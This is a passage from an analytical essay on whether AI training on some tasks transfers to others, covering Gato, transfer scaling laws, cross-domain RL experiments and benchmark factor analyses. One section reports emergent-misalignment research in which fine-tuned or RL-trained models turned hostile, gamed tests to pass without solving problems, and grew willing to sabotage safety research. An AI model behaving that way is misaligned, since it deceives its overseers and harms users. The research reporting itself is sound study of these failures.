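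GPT-3 also had clear gaps, including on RACE, a collection of school exam questions on which GPT-1 had set a record after fine-tuning. Although GPT-3 was more than a thousand times larger than GPT-1, its size did not make up for the lack of task-specific training on RACE, which is what we would expect under the weak reading. Later models perform far better than GPT-3, so this gap is little evidence of what is possible now.

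### Gato and transfer between unlike tasks

The GPT models worked only with text. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) described DeepMind's Gato, a single network with 1.2 billion weights that could play video games, caption images, chat and stack blocks with a robot arm. DeepMind converted all the training data, including camera images and the forces on a robot's joints, into one kind of sequence and trained Gato to predict the text and actions in it. On more than 450 of 604 control tasks, Gato scored over half as well as an expert agent.

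This breadth is weaker evidence for general training than it looks, because Gato learned most of its control tasks by imitating DeepMind's recordings of agents that had each learned a particular task by RL. Gato could therefore be a collection of separately trained skills in one network.

A better test is whether training on other tasks helped Gato learn new ones. DeepMind withheld four tasks from pretraining, then fine-tuned a smaller version of Gato on a limited number of demonstrations of each. For each task, it compared four versions of the model: one pretrained on all the remaining data, one only on tasks from the same family as the withheld task, one only on text and images, and one with no pretraining.

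- For swinging up a pole on a moving cart, pretraining on everything worked best and the same family came second. Text and images gave no benefit.
- For an assembly task with a simulated robot arm, the order was the same, but text and images made the result worse than no pretraining.
- For collecting apples in a 3D world, the same family was enough to come close to the maximum score, which left other tasks little room to help. Text and images did help here, possibly because the scenes look fairly natural.
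- For the Atari game *Boxing*, the network without any pretraining seemed to do best. Reed and colleagues suspect that the game looks too different from the rest of the data.

Transfer was much stronger on the real robot arm. Gato's pretraining data for this arm only showed it putting a red block on a blue one. The researchers spent under three hours recording 500 demonstrations of putting blue on green, and after fine-tuning, Gato succeeded at this new task 60% of the time. A network trained only on the blue-on-green data succeeded once in 200 attempts. Simulated demonstrations of the new task also improved Gato's performance, so pretraining may not explain the whole difference.

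Training Gato on one task therefore improved its performance on similar tasks, but sometimes had no effect on dissimilar ones or made it worse at them. DeepMind kept Gato small enough to control a robot in real time, which limits what we can conclude from these results. In the block-stacking tests, larger versions needed fewer demonstrations.

### The scaling law for transfer

In *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021) expressed the head start as an amount of data. They trained networks of many sizes to predict Python code. Some started from scratch, some had first learned from ordinary text, and others from an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages. They varied the amount of Python training data and measured each network's error on Python it had not seen.

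Suppose a network pretrained on text reaches a certain error after fine-tuning on D_F characters of Python. A network of the same size that starts from scratch needs more Python to reach the same error. The extra amount is the effective data transferred, D_T. It follows a simple formula:

D_T = k · (D_F)^α · N^β

N is the number of weights, not counting those that encode the vocabulary and word positions. The other three numbers come from fitting the formula to the results.

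| Pretraining data | k | α | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 |
| Half text, half other code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 |

The formula applies only when Python data is scarce. Hernandez and colleagues define scarce as at most a tenth of the data a network of that size would need to get within about 1% of its best possible performance.

Take a network with 40 million weights, pretrained on text and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, about the length of a short book. Then (300,000)^0.18 is about 9.68 and (40,000,000)^0.38 is about 774, so

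D_T ≈ 19,000 × 9.68 × 774 ≈ 142 million characters

Pretraining on text therefore had the same effect as multiplying the amount of Python data by about 475. Hernandez and colleagues found a factor of about 1,000 for the same case from their measured curves, so the formula is only roughly right here.

Using ten times as much Python raises D_T to about 216 million characters, but D_T is then only 72 times the amount of Python used. Making the network ten times larger instead raises D_T to about 342 million. For transfer from text, making the network ten times larger raises D_T about as much as using a hundred times as much Python.

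The strong reading implies that D_T should be close to zero, because learning to predict English should not help with Python. In the example, C is about 1/475 of C₀, measured in data and excluding pretraining. Some of this reduction may come from the English in Python programs, such as comments and function names. That is still transfer, and most office work involves at least as much English.

The small value of α supports the weak reading. Doubling D_T by adding only Python takes 2^(1/0.18), or about 47, times as much Python. Including 240 billion characters of other programming languages in pretraining also increased the effective data only about tenfold when there was almost no Python to learn from, and Hernandez and colleagues concluded that training on Python itself works much better.

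The value of β gives some support to the general-training view. By the same formula, a network ten times larger gets the same D_T from about 130 times less Python, so the need for targeted data falls quickly as models grow. But this effect comes from size rather than breadth, since β was 0.38 for both kinds of pretraining. The experiment also included no human learners, so it doesn't show how close C comes to Cₕ.

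Hernandez and colleagues also estimated that training on text alone would give a model the size of GPT-3 the equivalent of 370 million characters of Python, with practically no fine-tuning. They call this speculative because it goes far beyond the model sizes they tested. Predicting Python is also easier than writing a working program, and the law may not hold for RL. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) extended the question to several pairs of language datasets. It also describes experiments with bilingual models in which enlarging the model helped more than enlarging the pretraining data, consistent with the importance of model size in the Python results.

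### Whether the data already contained the tasks

A sceptic can accept these results for language models and still deny that they show transfer. The internet contains exam questions with answers, translated sentences, worked sums and a lot of code. Perhaps a model trained to predict all this text is being trained on thousands of tasks at once, and each test only measures how much training the model had on the task it tests.

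The simplest worry is that a model saw the test questions during training. Brown and colleagues searched GPT-3's training data for these questions and found that the overlap had little effect on scores for most datasets, though it may have inflated the scores on a few. GPT-3 could also use an invented word in a sentence after seeing it defined once, and it could not have copied that sentence from the internet.

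Hernandez and colleagues also worried that stray Python in their text might explain their results. Without fine-tuning, their larger models did about as well as if Python had made up 0.3% of the pretraining data, so they deliberately added that much. If stray Python had explained the original result, this would have doubled the effective data, but the effective data grew 4.5 times. They concluded that most of the head start came from the text itself.

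The best evidence for the sceptic comes from models that connect images with words. Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, studied 10 models that match images to captions and 24 that generate images from text. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 sets of test data, mostly objects such as a goldfish or an abbey, and counted how often each appeared in five collections of training data. Performance followed a log-linear pattern:

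performance ≈ a + b · log(number of examples)

This means each gain of the same size requires multiplying the number of examples by the same factor. If going from 100 pictures of a bird to 1,000 raises accuracy by ten points, raising it another ten points requires 10,000 pictures.

A simple explanation is less likely because the pattern remained after the researchers removed the 50 million training examples most similar to the tests, and appeared again in models trained only on artificial images and captions. The researchers also built a test from 290 of the rarest concepts, including the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. All 40 image-matching models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet, a standard test of everyday objects, by up to 20 percentage points. Parashar and colleagues, who studied rare concepts at about the same time, found supporting results, and earlier work had linked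 frequency to how well language models answer questions and reason about numbers.

Much of the difficulty with rare concepts is knowing what their names refer to, and a model can't work out what a tropical kingbird looks like from general ability if it has never come across one. A person can learn from only a few pictures, though. The tests did not show models a labelled photograph and ask them to find the same bird in others, which would be the fair comparison. Rare concepts may also be inherently harder, since telling two similar birds apart is more difficult than recognising an abbey. Performance on rare concepts dropped less for larger models, so the disadvantage may shrink with scale.

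Udandarao and colleagues' results give good reason to expect patchy performance on things that rarely appear in the data. This counts more against the general-training view than for the strong reading. Even if GPT-3's pretraining data included trivia questions, nobody at OpenAI had to assemble a training set for them. Broad data largely removes the human work of targeting the tasks it contains, so the tasks left to target are those that people rarely write about.

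*Closer to AGI?*, an essay from the technology publisher O'Reilly, raised a related problem soon after Gato appeared. It describes an article in which GPT-3 got basic facts about the United Methodist Church wrong, such as how often its general conference meets. A few gigabytes of church documents might fix this, but a system that had to be accurate on every topic might need a million such collections, or a billion. The essay recommends specialised training on top of a general model. It describes the weak reading well, but its example is a missing fact, which a model with a search tool can look up.

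### Narrow skills that need broad training

The evidence so far concerns whether broad training helps with a narrow task. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) examines whether some narrow tasks are practically impossible to learn without broad training.

The experiment used an artificial problem in which all the data is known. The network receives a string of 64 ones and zeros. In a simple task, it must work out whether the number of ones in four particular positions is odd or even, without being given the positions. Four such tasks use non-overlapping sets of positions, and extra digits indicate which task to do. In a composite task, the network must work out whether the number of ones across all 16 positions is odd or even.

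Learning the composite task directly is very hard. There are 635,376 ways to choose 4 positions out of 64, but almost 500 trillion ways to choose 16. Finding 15 of the right positions doesn't help either, because the unknown value at the last one leaves odd and even equally likely.

The researchers trained 40 networks on the composite task alone, and none had learned it after two billion examples. When they mixed in the four simple tasks, 27 of 40 learned it, typically within 200 million examples. A network probably learns to solve the simple tasks first and then only has to combine the four answers. Networks with two layers for intermediate results did better than networks with one, as expected if this is the reason.

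The strong reading is wrong here, because separate training on the composite skill failed completely within the time allowed. Much of human education is similar. Someone who tried to learn bookkeeping only from finished company accounts, without knowing arithmetic or how to read, might never learn it.

Michaud and colleagues call their task fairly contrived, and it is unclear how many real skills behave like this. They point out that a self-driving car doesn't need to learn from a large body of text. The experiment also doesn't support making training data as broad as possible, because the extra tasks were exactly the parts of the harder task. Broad data is useful when developers don't know what those parts are. If they do know, they can put the parts in a curriculum and leave out everything else.

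The researchers also tested ways to make a small specialist out of a general model. For predicting Python files, cutting down a Llama model with one billion weights and retraining it briefly took less data than training a new network of the same size. But they could not find a set of neurons for Python that they could simply keep. After retraining, removing neurons at random worked about as well as removing those that seemed least important for Python. If general ability were a sum of separate skills, those skills might occupy separate parts of the network, and choosing which neurons to keep should then have made more difference.

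### General models against specialists

In 2023 the financial data company Bloomberg trained BloombergGPT, a language model with 50 billion weights, on data that was about half financial documents. GPT-4, which OpenAI had not designed for finance, soon did better on most of the financial tests researchers gave both models. Bloomberg's specialised data did not make up for a weaker general model. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of breadth, since OpenAI also spent far more on training.

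In 2025, Michaud and colleagues wrote that the most competent AI systems in any particular domain are general ones. This is a little too sweeping, but they were right that developers now build most systems for a single field by fine-tuning a general model.

General and specialised training can also alternate. *SEAgent* (2025) describes AI agents that learn to operate computer programs. An agent trained on all the programs at once did worse than specialists that each trained on one program. The researchers then taught a single model from the specialists' successful attempts and trained it further across all the programs. This generalist outperformed the specialists. The method resembles DeepSeek's merging of its specialists.

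The leading systems in protein structure prediction, chess and weather forecasting are still specialists, trained on plentiful data from their own fields. AlphaFold learned from known protein structures, the best chess programs from enormous numbers of chess positions, and weather models from decades of observations. Hernandez and colleagues found that pretraining on general data stops helping when specialized data is this plentiful. When they had plenty of Python, their small pretrained networks did worse than networks trained only on Python, even with 10 or 100 times the data that should have been enough. They called this ossification, because pretraining seemed to set the weights in a way that later training could not fully undo. Large models might behave differently, and better settings might have solved the problem.

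Matching a person in these fields, as in folding laundry, doesn't require beating the best specialist. A general system could forecast weather as a human meteorologist does, by consulting a specialised model.

### When more breadth makes a model worse

Specialist models can also outperform general ones because, as Goldfeder and colleagues described, tasks compete for a general model's capacity. Multilingual models are the standard example. In a 2020 study, researchers at Facebook trained models of a fixed size on an increasing number of languages. At first, languages with little text benefited from the others. Beyond a certain number, performance fell across languages, including those with plenty of text. The researchers called this the curse of multilinguality and found that a larger model could reduce it.

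Gato may have had the same problem with Atari games. It did at least as well as an average person on 23 of them, while a network of the same design and size trained only on Atari did so on 44. Reed and colleagues expected a larger Gato to do better and noted that it might have closed the gap.

If the interference comes from a shortage of weights, developers can reduce it by adding more, and people who speak five languages show that learning many skills need not ruin each one. Such interference is a drawback of general training, but it isn't evidence that each skill needs its own training. Interference from misleading experience would be harder to remove. Pretraining on text and images made the small version of Gato worse at the assembly task than no pretraining did. A shortage of weights is a less obvious explanation for that result, because the network only had to do one task after fine-tuning.

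### What is left of each reading

These results contradict the strong reading as a general claim about human skills. It still fairly describes a few pairs of tasks, such as learning to play *Boxing* after training on Gato's other data. Most occupations have much more in common than these tasks do, and broad pretraining is best at providing what they share.

The weak reading is still tenable as a claim about how much targeted data a skill needs after broad training, and that amount varies. GPT-3 needed a few dozen examples or none for some language tasks, while tasks involving rare birds and unfamiliar video games took much more data. In most of these experiments larger models also needed less, so a defender of the weak reading has to expect the decline to level off before models need as little as a person does. None of the experiments gave a person and a model the same new task and the same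 material to learn it from, so they don't show how far models are from that point.

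## Does reinforcement learning on some tasks improve performance on others?

Pretraining gives a model some initial ability at many tasks, but developers have to choose particular tasks for RL, because someone must supply the problems and a way to score the answers. If practice at mathematics also made a model better at law and bookkeeping, a limited set of training environments could cover many jobs, but if it helped only with mathematics, developers would need an environment for nearly every skill.

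### How a transfer experiment works

Researchers start with a base model, which has had pretraining but no later training. They test it in several domains, such as mathematics, programming and science, and then run RL on problems from only one of them. For each problem, the model writes a group of solutions and a program checks the final answers, giving 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The usual algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt with the rest of its group. In its simplest form, attempt i gets an advantage of

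Aᵢ = rᵢ − (r₁ + r₂ + … + r_G) / G

where rᵢ is the attempt's score and G is the number of attempts. Training makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and the others less likely. If 4 of 16 attempts are correct, each correct one has an advantage of 0.75 and each wrong one −0.25. If all 16 fail, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. This kind of RL can only build on solutions that the model already finds now and then.

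The researchers then repeat all the tests. They count a gain in a domain with no training problems as transfer. To separate the effect of RL from the effect of the problems, they often fine-tune another copy of the base model to reproduce worked solutions to the same problems, usually written by a stronger model. The RL copy learns from its own attempts instead.

Such experiments have a weakness that affects many of the results below. A base model has had little practice at following instructions, so it may work out the right answer but not present it in the form the scoring program expects. Any training that teaches the model to mark its final answer clearly will raise its scores in every domain, which can be mistaken for transfer of skill.

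### Training on mathematics alone

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, used 47,000 mathematics problems and Qwen3-14B-Base, a model with 14 billion weights from the Chinese company Alibaba. They trained one copy by RL and fine-tuned another on solutions from a larger Qwen model, keeping only solutions with correct final answers. These are some of the scores, in per cent:

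| Test | Base model | Fine-tuned | RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | 13.0 | 52.0 | 55.7 |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| CoQA (questions about a passage) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 28.2 |
| HaluEval (spotting invented facts) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

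Both copies learned a similar amount of mathematics. Fine-tuning made the model worse at programming and much worse at following instructions, while RL did not lower performance on any of these tests. The RL copy also gained 11 points in programming without training on any programming problems. Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 publicly available models of various sizes and found that those trained by RL carried their gains in mathematics over to other tasks better than those trained by fine-tuning.

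The likely reason is that RL reinforces some of the model's own ways of writing, whereas fine-tuning pulls it towards another model's. When asked to write an email resigning from a job, the fine-tuned copy departed from the base model's preferred tokens 158 times and the RL copy 14 times. The fine-tuned copy often did so to insert words such as "wait" and "alternatively" that belong in a long calculation. *How and Why LLMs Generalize* (Bai, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared the same trained models and found that the total change in the weights was about equal, so the difference is not due to RL changing the weights less.

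It is less clear whether RL on mathematics improved other skills or only left them intact. Huan and colleagues measure transfer with an index, which is the average relative gain, (new score − old score) / old score, on a group of tests divided by the average relative gain on mathematics tests. The RL copy's index was 29% for tests that need little reasoning, but almost nine tenths of that comes from CoQA, where the score rose from 10.0 to 28.2. GPT-3 scored over 80 on CoQA in 2020 without being shown any examples. The scoring rules may differ, but a 2025 model that scores 10 is probably failing to answer in the expected form. Without CoQA, the index falls to about 5%.

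Bai and colleagues reached a similar conclusion after sorting questions by the main skill each requires: calculating, listing cases, simulating a process, recalling facts or finding errors. On mathematics questions, the fine-tuned 14-billion-weight model did worse than the base model at calculating, simulating and recalling facts, while RL kept the five skills more even. On tasks that need little reasoning, both kinds of training helped only slightly. The two papers share an author and their largest models, so this isn't independent confirmation.

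Fine-tuning on one mathematical skill can even damage a closely related one. In *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (October 2026), Zouak, Boukhalfa and colleagues trained a Qwen model with four billion weights to find counterexamples to false theorems (9, for example, disproves the claim that every odd number above 1 is prime). After fine-tuning on only false statements, the share of true theorems that the model recognised as true fell from 27% to zero. Further training with RL, also on only false statements, raised it to 65%, but this depended on the reward. When the researchers also gave partial credit for incomplete counterexamples, the model became just as good at finding counterexamples but recognised only 34% of true theorems.

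Procedures may transfer to new subjects more readily than knowledge does. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Can Tool-Integrated Reinforcement Learning Generalize Across Diverse Domains?*, ran RL on mathematics problems while letting the model write and run Python programs. Without this training, access to Python lowered a 32-billion-weight model's score on GPQA from 38.6% to 35.1%. The model trained on mathematics scored 46.4%. It also scored 82.3% on a collection of questions from subjects including physics, business and biology, compared with 68.5% for the untrained model without Python. Such transfer is plausible because writing a short program can help solve problems in chemical equilibrium as well as number theory. But Chen and colleagues were testing their own method, and they compared it with an instruction-tuned version of the model, while their RL started from the base version,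 so we can't attribute the whole gain to practice with Python.

Even learning mathematics took far more practice than a person needs. Bai and colleagues describe an RL run of 140 steps, each with 512 problems and 16 attempts per problem, or about 1.1 million attempts. Transfer from that practice usefully reduces the training developers need to do on other tasks, but C can fall far below that level and still be well above Cₕ.

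### Which domains help which

Training in only one domain gives little evidence about whether mathematics is special. In *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) therefore took 3,000 problems from each of six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic, reading tables, and simulation (predicting a program's inputs or outputs without running it). They trained Qwen models with 7 and 32 billion weights on each domain separately and on all six together.

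Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved after reinforcement learning in other domains. Results on logic, simulation and tables improved mainly after training in the same domain, though the larger model also improved a little on tables after training in other domains. Training in other domains helped a lot on simple programming exercises but much less on competition problems in programming and mathematics.

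Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) found the same asymmetry in *When Domains Interact*, using 5,000 problems per domain and a smaller Qwen model with four billion weights. The table gives the percentage-point change in accuracy between the first and last steps of training.

| Trained on | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Mixed puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | +25.7 | +9.0 | +9.0 | +3.8 |
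| Science | +20.8 | +27.3 | +3.6 | +2.3 |
| Logic | +24.2 | +13.4 | +76.6 | +3.4 |
| Mixed puzzles | +18.2 | +18.5 | +12.8 | +26.7 |

The logic problems are all set on an island where knights always tell the truth and knaves always lie, and the model must work out who is which. Training on these problems improved the model's mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, but training on mathematics hardly improved its performance on the logic problems.

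Both teams suggest that pretraining explains this. They think the base model has already seen a lot of mathematics, so almost any RL gets it to use what it has learned, but it has seen few logic puzzles and must learn to solve them during RL. This explanation fits the results, but neither team tested it by varying the pretraining data, and Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate it from other explanations.

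Another possible explanation is that training taught the model to put its answers in a usable form. GPQA, the science test, offers four options per question, so guessing should give 25%. The base model scored about 10%, and after training on mathematics it scored 19.6%. Both scores are worse than guessing, so much of this gain probably came from producing a usable answer more often. Some of the gains in mathematics may have the same cause. Cheng and colleagues guarded against this by training until scores levelled off and by checking that the larger model, which follows instructions better, showed a similar pattern.

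Comparing the trained models with each other avoids much of the problem, since all of them have practised presenting an answer. In mathematics, the difference was fairly small: the model trained on mathematics scored 66.3% and the one trained on logic scored 60.6%. In logic, the model trained on logic scored 97.7% and the others scored between 26% and 33%. That difference is too large for presentation alone to explain, but it may still exaggerate how separate logical skill is, because the logic-trained model practised the one kind of puzzle in the test. Training on the mixed set, which had 36 kinds of puzzle, raised the logic score to only 29%.

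These results support the weak reading for skills that pretraining covers poorly. The targeted training can be small, since 5,000 problems were enough to master knights and knaves puzzles. But a computer can generate and check unlimited puzzles of this kind, while the exceptions in one firm's accounts are much harder to turn into thousands of scored problems.

### Whether broader RL transfers further

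The most important question for the general-training view is whether training a model on more domains improves its performance in domains it wasn't trained on. Cheng and colleagues provide a small test. They trained two models on 92,000 problems from all six domains and compared them with models that other teams had trained from the same base on mathematics or on a range of science subjects. Two of the tests, IFEval and LiveBench, lay outside the six domains. The broadly trained model with seven billion weights came third of four on IFEval and second on LiveBench. The one with 32 billion weights scored 34.3 on LiveBench, while two models trained on mathematics scored 28.8 and 28.3. It tied with the better of those two on IFEval. The benefit of breadth was small and appeared only in the larger model, but six domains are few and the teams used different amounts of data.

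In the smaller experiment, a model trained on the mixture did about as well in each trained domain as a specialist, and sometimes better. Both trained on the same 3,000 problems from that domain, and the mixture model also trained on 15,000 from the others. Adding the other domains therefore did little harm, so developers could combine domains without having to choose between skills.

Training on one domain after another was riskier. When Yang and colleagues trained a model on mathematics and then science, it scored 83.3% in mathematics and 40.8% in science. With the order reversed, it scored 77.8% and 25.4%. In another comparison, a model scored 88.1% on the logic test after training on logic alone, 95.4% after training on all three domains mixed together, and 63.8% after training on science, mathematics and finally logic. Logic came last, so no later training could have made the model forget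 it. The earlier training seems to have made logic harder to learn, much as pretraining sometimes hindered the small networks that Hernandez and colleagues trained on large amounts of Python code.

The best training data for one domain is also not always the best for others. When Cheng and colleagues replaced a range of mathematics problems with mainly difficult ones, the model's score on AIME rose from 15.8% to 21.7%, but its score on simple programming exercises fell from 82.3% to 73.1%. A developer who wants the highest mathematics score might therefore choose data that transfers badly to other domains, which would make skills look more separate than they need to be.

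### Whether RL adds ability or brings it out

If RL on mathematics improves programming, the improvement could come from something the model learned while doing mathematics. Or the model could already have had the programming ability from pretraining, with RL only making it more reliable. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart by giving models many attempts at each problem. Their measure, pass@k, is the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

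pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

A model that succeeds on 2% of attempts will usually seem incapable if tested once, but it has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 128 attempts.

Suppose a base model solves problem A 30% of the time and problem B 2% of the time. After RL, it solves A 90% of the time and B never. With one attempt per problem, its average success rate rises from 16% to 45% because it solves A more reliably. With 128 attempts per problem, the average chance that at least one succeeds falls from 96% to 50% because the model can no longer solve B.

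Yue and colleagues found this pattern in mathematics, programming and questions about images, in models with up to 32 billion weights. RL models did better with one attempt, but base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, a 32-billion-weight base model solved about 9% more of the problems than its RL version with 128 attempts per problem. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain this, because when the researchers read the base model's solutions to 25 very hard school-level problems it had solved, they found at least one with valid reasoning for 24 of them. They concluded that the tested RL methods mainly made models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach, while fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions could give a model ways of reasoning that it previously lacked.

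Several other experiments cited by Cheng and colleagues support the same conclusion. Qwen models improved greatly at mathematics after RL with random or deliberately wrong rewards, or with a single training problem. A random reward contains no information about mathematics, so the models must already have had the ability. The effect was much weaker in other families of models.

Other studies found that the base model does not always catch up. Cheng and colleagues reproduced Yue's crossover on competition mathematics with their 7-billion-weight model, where the base model caught up at 64 attempts, but their 32-billion-weight RL model stayed ahead throughout the range they tested. On zebra puzzles, which ask who owns which animal and lives in which house, RL increased the number of solvable puzzles at both sizes. Making the model's answers more varied also reduced RL's disadvantage when many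 attempts were allowed, so part of the apparent loss of ability may be a loss of variety. They also cite Liu and colleagues, who found that longer RL led to solutions that the base model did not reach even with extensive sampling, particularly where the base model had done poorly.

Lin, Yang and colleagues (2026) report further examples in *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Human-Inspired Reward Shaping*, although they were studying a different question. After ordinary RL on mathematics, a small Llama model from Meta solved 43.7% of one set of competition problems when given 64 attempts at each, up from 22.5%. Another small model fell from 85.0% to 84.0% on a different test. Gao Huang worked on both this paper and Yue's, so the difference is unlikely to come from rival groups choosing tests that favor their views. However, the measurements stop at 64 attempts, and some of Yue's base models overtook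 the RL-trained ones only with more attempts than that.

Better presentation can also raise pass@k. In Zouak and colleagues' counterexample experiment, the base model solved 49% of problems in eight attempts, the fine-tuned model solved 64%, and the model with further RL solved 68%. Most of the gain came before RL. Some of it probably had little to do with mathematics, because fewer than half of the base model's answers were in a form that the checker could use.

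RL most plausibly does both. When a pretrained model has a useful but unreliable ability, RL mostly makes it reliable. When the model almost always fails, RL can add ability if there are easier problems to start from, so the base model's initial success rate is not a permanent limit. For example, if all 16 attempts at a puzzle fail, the model learns nothing from them. After practice on simpler puzzles, it may solve that puzzle once in 16 attempts, and GRPO can then reinforce the success.

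If pretraining had already supplied the programming ability, mathematics training only made it usable. We should then expect the gains from RL to transfer easily to subjects that pretraining covers well and poorly to the rest, which is what Cheng and Yang found. More mathematics training would not make a model good at bookkeeping if it had never learned the relevant methods in pretraining. Anyone who extrapolates from programming to all human work has to assume that pretraining has prepared the model equally well for the other work.

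The distinction can matter less to an employer, though. A bookkeeper who gets the accounts right once in 50 attempts is useless unless someone can pick out the correct version. Raising that rate to nine in ten is worth paying for, whether or not it adds an ability in Yue's sense.

### When narrow training changes behaviour broadly

Other experiments found that narrow training can have very wide effects. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant answering requests for code with insecure code, without mentioning the security holes. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to questions unrelated to code, including some that said AI should rule over people. On a selected set of questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model almost never did.

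In control experiments, training on secure code did not have this effect, and neither did training on insecure code that the user had requested for a security class. The insecure code was equally bad whether or not the user had asked for it, so the model probably generalised from the willingness to harm users that the unrequested code implied.

Follow-up work found the effect in other settings. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (Turner, Soligo and colleagues, 2025) reports it in models with as few as half a billion weights, trained on bad medical advice. OpenAI researchers also produced it with RL, by rewarding a reasoning model for wrong answers. Further training on a few hundred harmless examples largely reversed the effect in a fine-tuned model. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes a model that learned to cheat in programming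 environments, for instance by making tests pass without solving the problem. The model also became more willing to sabotage safety research and cooperate with malicious users. When researchers told the model that cheating was acceptable in this setting, it still cheated, but most of the wider misbehaviour disappeared.

These experiments show that training on a narrow task can have broad effects, but they aren't evidence that skills spread as well as dispositions, which are tendencies to use one's abilities in a certain way. GPT-4o could already write a hostile answer because its training data included plenty of hostile text. The further training only had to make that behaviour more likely, and a single change can do this in every conversation. A skill, however, requires the right content for each task. A bookkeeping system that becomes careless at one firm may well be careless at the next,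 but it will still have to learn the second firm's approval rules.

A model that checks its work, breaks problems into steps and doesn't give up early will do better in many subjects. Huan and colleagues found that RL mainly changed the model's use of a small number of words, including logical connectives such as "but" and "so". Part of what looks like a transfer of mathematical skill may be the spread of such habits. They can only improve the use of knowledge that the model already has or can look up. They would help our bookkeeper notice a strange payment, but the bookkeeper still wouldn't know that the finance director approves payments of that kind orally.

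### How far the public evidence reaches

All the experiments that measured transfer between subjects used models with at most 32 billion weights, and the ones described here mainly tested Qwen models. These are the models that improved so much with random rewards, so their mathematical ability may be unusually easy to bring out. If so, these experiments overstate how well RL transfers to mathematics in general. Zouak and colleagues found the same damage from fine-tuning in one of Google's Gemma models, but that experiment covered only two skills within mathematics.

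Greater scale could instead increase the gains from training in other domains. In Cheng's experiments, the larger model gained slightly more from other domains and kept its advantage in repeated attempts, as we would expect if RL can draw on more abilities in a better pretrained model. But two model sizes are not enough to establish a trend. Some public work was still small in late 2026, when Zouak and colleagues ran their training on a single consumer graphics card.

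The tests are also unlike most jobs. Even those labelled as needing no reasoning use short questions with answers that a program can check, so they can't show whether skill spreads from verifiable tasks to unverifiable ones, as Dario Amodei claims. They also don't measure how much practice a trained model needs to learn a new domain. A model trained on mathematics could show no immediate gain in logic but then learn it from half as many puzzles as it would have needed without that training. This kind of transfer matters most for C, and these experiments would mostly fail to detect it.

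Frontier developers can test whether training on some tasks improves performance on others much better than outsiders can, because they can train far larger models and leave some environments out of training. They publish the scores of finished models but rarely compare models trained with and without particular environments, so outsiders can't tell how much of a new model's improvement at a task came from practice on that task.

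## Do AI systems get better at everything together?

Developers publish their models' scores on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing AI systems, so outsiders can check whether those scores rise together. If the models that do best at mathematics also do best at law and programming, one underlying ability might explain all three. If every skill instead came from its own training, a model's strengths might depend on which skills its developer had worked on.

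### How to find a common factor

Psychologists have studied the same question in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a single factor, g, to explain this. Researchers now apply the same statistics to AI models' benchmark scores.

The scores in this example are invented. The number in brackets is how far each score is from that test's average, in units of ten points.

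| Model | Mathematics | Programming | Law | Average distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 (−2) | 40 (−1) | 70 (0) | −1 |
| B | 30 (−1) | 50 (0) | 50 (−2) | −1 |
| C | 40 (0) | 30 (−2) | 60 (−1) | −1 |
| D | 50 (+1) | 60 (+1) | 80 (+1) | +1 |
| E | 60 (+2) | 70 (+2) | 90 (+2) | +2 |

The correlation between any two of these tests is 0.7, where 1 means the scores rise and fall exactly together and 0 means they show no such pattern. Principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of the tests that captures the most difference between models. Because the three correlations are equal, each test gets the same weight, so this sum, called the first component, ranks the models in the same order as the last column.

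To measure how much it captures, square the 15 distances in brackets and add them up, which gives 30. Then replace each distance with its model's average and do the same. The total is now 24, so the first component explains 24/30, or 80%, of the variance. When K tests all have the same positive correlation r with one another, a formula gives the same answer:

share = (1 + (K − 1) · r) / K = (1 + 2 × 0.7) / 3 = 0.8

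The other 20% can still matter. Models A, B and C have the same average, but a law firm would do much better with A than with B.

### What researchers found in language models

Four analyses of AI models' test scores each found one dominant factor. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analysed base models. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used models from Hugging Face, a website where people share models, and removed near-copies. The other two are *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) and the research institute Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* (2025), which used a wider range of tests.

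| Analysis | Models | Tests | Variance explained by the first factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | knowledge, common sense, mathematics, programming | nearly 80% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 text tests | 66% |
| *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* | 156 | 10 widely used benchmarks | 75% |
| Epoch AI | those with at least 8 scores | benchmarks from 2023 onwards, including video, computer use and games | about half |

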